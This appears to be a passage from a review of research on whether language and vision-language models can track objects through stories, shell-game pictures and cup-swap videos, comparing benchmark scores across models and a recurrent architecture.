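A model might guess that a letter is in a drawer because people often keep letters in drawers. To check for this, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented words, such as "pothlard", or with things that nobody could put in a drawer, such as a volcano or justice. Accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the original, even though the models assigned the stories with invented words a probability at least 10¹⁷ times lower than the ordinary ones. Knowledge of where people usually keep things therefore can't explain the scores.

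### Why small models pass this test and fail the boxes task

Earlier work on the boxes task found reliable tracking only in models with at least 7 billion parameters and extensive training on code. Pythia with 410 million parameters is less than a tenth of that size, and most of its training data was ordinary text. But the training data for both Pythia and OLMo 2 included some code, so Drożdż and Heilbron can't say whether a model could learn to track objects without code.

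The boxes task also requires a model to list the exact contents of a box, while the stories require only the location of one object. A model that places each object correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would name all three objects in a full box only 73% of the time (0.9³). A boxes problem can have 12 operations on seven boxes, whereas the published examples of the hardest stories have four placements or moves. Forced-choice scoring is also lenient, because a model gets full credit for giving the right continuation even a slightly higher probability. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude, with good support, that the size a model needs depends on how researchers measure tracking.

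### The last place mentioned with the object

A reader could also answer these questions by simply choosing the last place mentioned with the object. Drożdż and Heilbron did not test this rule, but it gave the right answer for all 22 examples in their appendix when checked by hand for this report. The check took the last container named in the last sentence that said where the object went. The 22 examples include one open and one forced-choice example for each combination of level and object.

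A model could get nine of the 11 forced-choice examples right with an even cruder rule: link each object with any container mentioned in the same sentence. In three of the nine, the wrong continuation takes the object out of a container that the story never mentioned. In the other six, the story mentions the container, but never in the same sentence as the object. The order of events matters only in the remaining two examples, where the wrong container is the object's previous location.

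The full test set may have different proportions, but its stories come from templates like these, so the last-place rule should work on nearly all of them. Using invented words doesn't prevent this, because the rule works whatever the object is called. The rule would fail if Sophia tipped everything in the basket into a drawer and the story didn't name the objects, as in Kim and Schuster's harder version of the boxes task. The stories also contain nothing like the second pill that exposed the removal failures.

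Applying the rule to ordinary prose still takes some skill, and the smallest Pythia model scored barely above chance. The results therefore show that quite small models can find and use the latest relevant sentence in a story, but not that they can work out a location that no sentence states.

### The same swaps in text and in pictures

*MET-Bench* (Cohen and Mooney, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on the same changes described in text and shown in images. In one task, a shell game, a ball starts under one of three numbered shells, and pairs of shells then swap places ten times. The text version gives each swap as a phrase such as "1 swap 3". The image version gives each swap as a picture of the shells with two of the numbers highlighted in green. The starting position and the answer are text in both versions.

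| Model | How it answered | Swaps in text | Swaps in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Directly | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o | Written steps | 98.2 | 36.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Written steps | 100 | 77.4 |
| o4-mini | Reasoning model | 100 | 33.0 |
| o3 | Reasoning model | 100 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning model | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | Reasoning model | 100 | 99.0 |

(Percentages correct. Guessing scores 33.3%.)

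Without written steps, GPT-4o did no better than guessing in either the text or the image version, as one would expect from the results on permutations. With written steps, it got nearly all of the text games right but improved little on the image games. Three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, got all or nearly all of the ten-swap games right in both versions. In a longer test with 20 images, only Gemini 2.5 Pro still beat guessing.

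Another task uses ten moves from real chess games, and the model has to give the final board. Most squares don't change in ten moves, so repeating the starting board gets 74.9% of them right, much like repeating the starting contents in the boxes task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answering directly, got 96.1% of squares right from text but only 70.2% from images, which is worse than repeating the starting board. On the squares that had changed, it got 90.0% right from text and 30.7% from images.

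### Reading a picture and using it

Cohen and Mooney tested whether the models were misreading the pictures. They showed six models one swap at a time and asked which shells were changing places, and all six were right every time. They then split the task into two stages, in which the model first turned each picture into text and then tracked the ball from its own text. This raised GPT-4o's score from 36.6% to 98.2%, the same as on the text version. GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model, went from 32.4% to 91.8%. The chess results were less clear because some models also misread the moves, and GPT-4o-mini identified only 44.7% of them.

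Cohen and Mooney conclude that the main weakness is reasoning about images rather than perceiving them. The shell-game results support this, but "reasoning" could cover several kinds of failure. A model that writes out its steps could have carried out the two-stage procedure itself, by transcribing the ten pictures before tracking the ball. Perhaps the models misread the pictures or lost their order when given all ten at once, which a test with one picture at a time wouldn't detect.

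Training on the text form of the shell game did not carry over to the image form, or vice versa. Cohen and Mooney used reinforcement learning to train the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on the game. Training on text raised its text score from 37.6% to 92.2% but left its image score at 27.4%. Training on images raised its image score from 32.8% to 90.4% but left its text score at 39.4%. If the model had learned a general way of following the ball, each kind of training should have helped with both.

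In a third task, from the video game Minecraft, the model is given the current scene and a list of actions, such as walking forward eight blocks, and picks the resulting scene from four options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% when the scenes were text descriptions and 41.8% when they were screenshots. This gap is weaker evidence about tracking, because the descriptions state the player's position and the nearby blocks, which a model has to infer from a screenshot.

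### Identical cups on video

MET-Bench's pictures mark the shells that change places, whereas in a real shell game the only clue is the movement itself. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) first looked at cup games in the Perception Test, a collection of real videos. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on these games. But a model could answer some of them from a single frame, because the cups were transparent or looked different from one another, or because the clip ended with a person lifting the cups. Liu and Lee removed these clips and kept only those with three cups and at least one swap. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on the remaining 65 clips, about the same as guessing.

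Their own test, VET-Bench, consists of generated videos in which no single frame gives the answer. Fifty videos show a ball under one of three identical cups, and fifty show a queen among three cards that turn face down. Each video then shows five swaps of two seconds each, so a model that samples one frame per second still gets two frames of every swap.

All 16 existing models that Liu and Lee tested scored close to chance. Most were nearly perfect when nothing moved, but accuracy dropped sharply after a single swap. Gemini 3 Pro often wrote a coherent list of swaps that didn't match the video. When nothing moved, it could identify where the ball started, but when asked where the ball ended up, it sometimes described swaps that hadn't happened. These models had trouble recognizing what happened in the video, whereas the models in MET-Bench's shell game could recognize what happened in at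 least one picture at a time. Liu and Lee describe the task as easy for people but give no measured human score.

They also proved that tracking five or more identical objects on video is as hard as tracking permutations of five objects. The same theoretical limit therefore applies to transformers that answer without written steps, but it can't explain a failure with three cups and one swap.

Liu and Lee had more success with Molmo2, a model trained to follow objects in video. It could list an object's coordinates on request, but its accuracy was near chance when it was asked where the ball was. They fine-tuned it on 300 text-only examples to write the coordinates at half-second intervals before answering. Its accuracy then rose to 91%.

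### Newer models on the shell game

About half a year after every existing model was found to be near chance, *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 solved 94% of the cup videos and 96% of the card videos, and that GPT-6.1 solved all of them. On 107 real cup games from the Perception Test, GPT-5.5 scored 68.2% and GPT-6.1 scored 92.5%. GPT-6.1 still scored 91.3% when the researchers mirrored these videos left to right, so it probably hadn't memorized the answers. Open models from eight families were still near chance on VET-Bench. Liu and Lee's fine-tuned Molmo2 fell to 32.7% on the real games, so what it had learned from generated videos did not transfer to real ones.

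Yang and colleagues also built a system in which a separate program follows each cup, and the language model only has to identify the cup the ball was under just after it disappeared. This raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 28% to 100% on the generated cup videos. When the researchers gave it the same tracks but asked where the ball was at the end, it scored 28% again. On the real games, the system lowered GPT-6.1's score from 92.5% to 71.0%, mostly because the program followed the wrong cup or lost one.

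Longer games still reveal differences between the strongest models. In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) extended the cup videos from 5 swaps to 16 and MET-Bench's shell game from 10 pictures to 50.

| Model | Cup video, 5 swaps | Cup video, 16 swaps | Pictures, 10 swaps | Pictures, 50 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, direct answer | 30 | 32 | 34 | 35 |
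| GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | 84 | 78 | 99 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 96 | 34 | 97.6 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 100 | 37 | 91.6 | 38 |
| RecurrentVLM | 100 | 91 | 99.6 | 99 |

(Percentages correct. Guessing scores 33.3%.)

Claude Opus 5.5 followed five people through 1,000 room swaps without an error in Lee's text documents, but it was close to chance after 50 swaps shown in pictures. The two tests also differ in other ways, but the results suggest that some frontier models still track long sequences worse in images than in text. GPT-6 Sol did almost as well with 50 pictures as with 10.

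### A model that updates as it watches

RecurrentVLM is Ye and colleagues' modification of Qwen3.5-4B. Each attention layer can use its own outputs for earlier frames, so it can start from the ball's last position and apply the latest swap. In an ordinary transformer, a layer can use only its inputs for those frames. Ye and colleagues trained both models in the table to name the ball's position after every few frames, and both then answered the test questions with a single token.

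Probes suggest why the ordinary version failed on long games. For every two swaps, the ball's position became readable about one attention layer later, and after about ten swaps the model had no layers left. Researchers had looked for similar layer-by-layer updating in the boxes task but had not found it. In RecurrentVLM, a probe could usually read the position after the fourth attention layer, even in games with 100 swaps.

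Ye and colleagues also tested whether the model used this information by replacing the stored results partway through one game with those from another. After the swap, 98% of the answers switched to fit the second game, so the model relies on this running record.

With its running record, RecurrentVLM scored 1.8 points lower overall than the ordinary fine-tuned model on the Perception Test's wider range of questions. It did better on questions about the state of things after an action, but 7.7 points worse on recalling the order of events, apparently because newer states had overwritten details of earlier ones.
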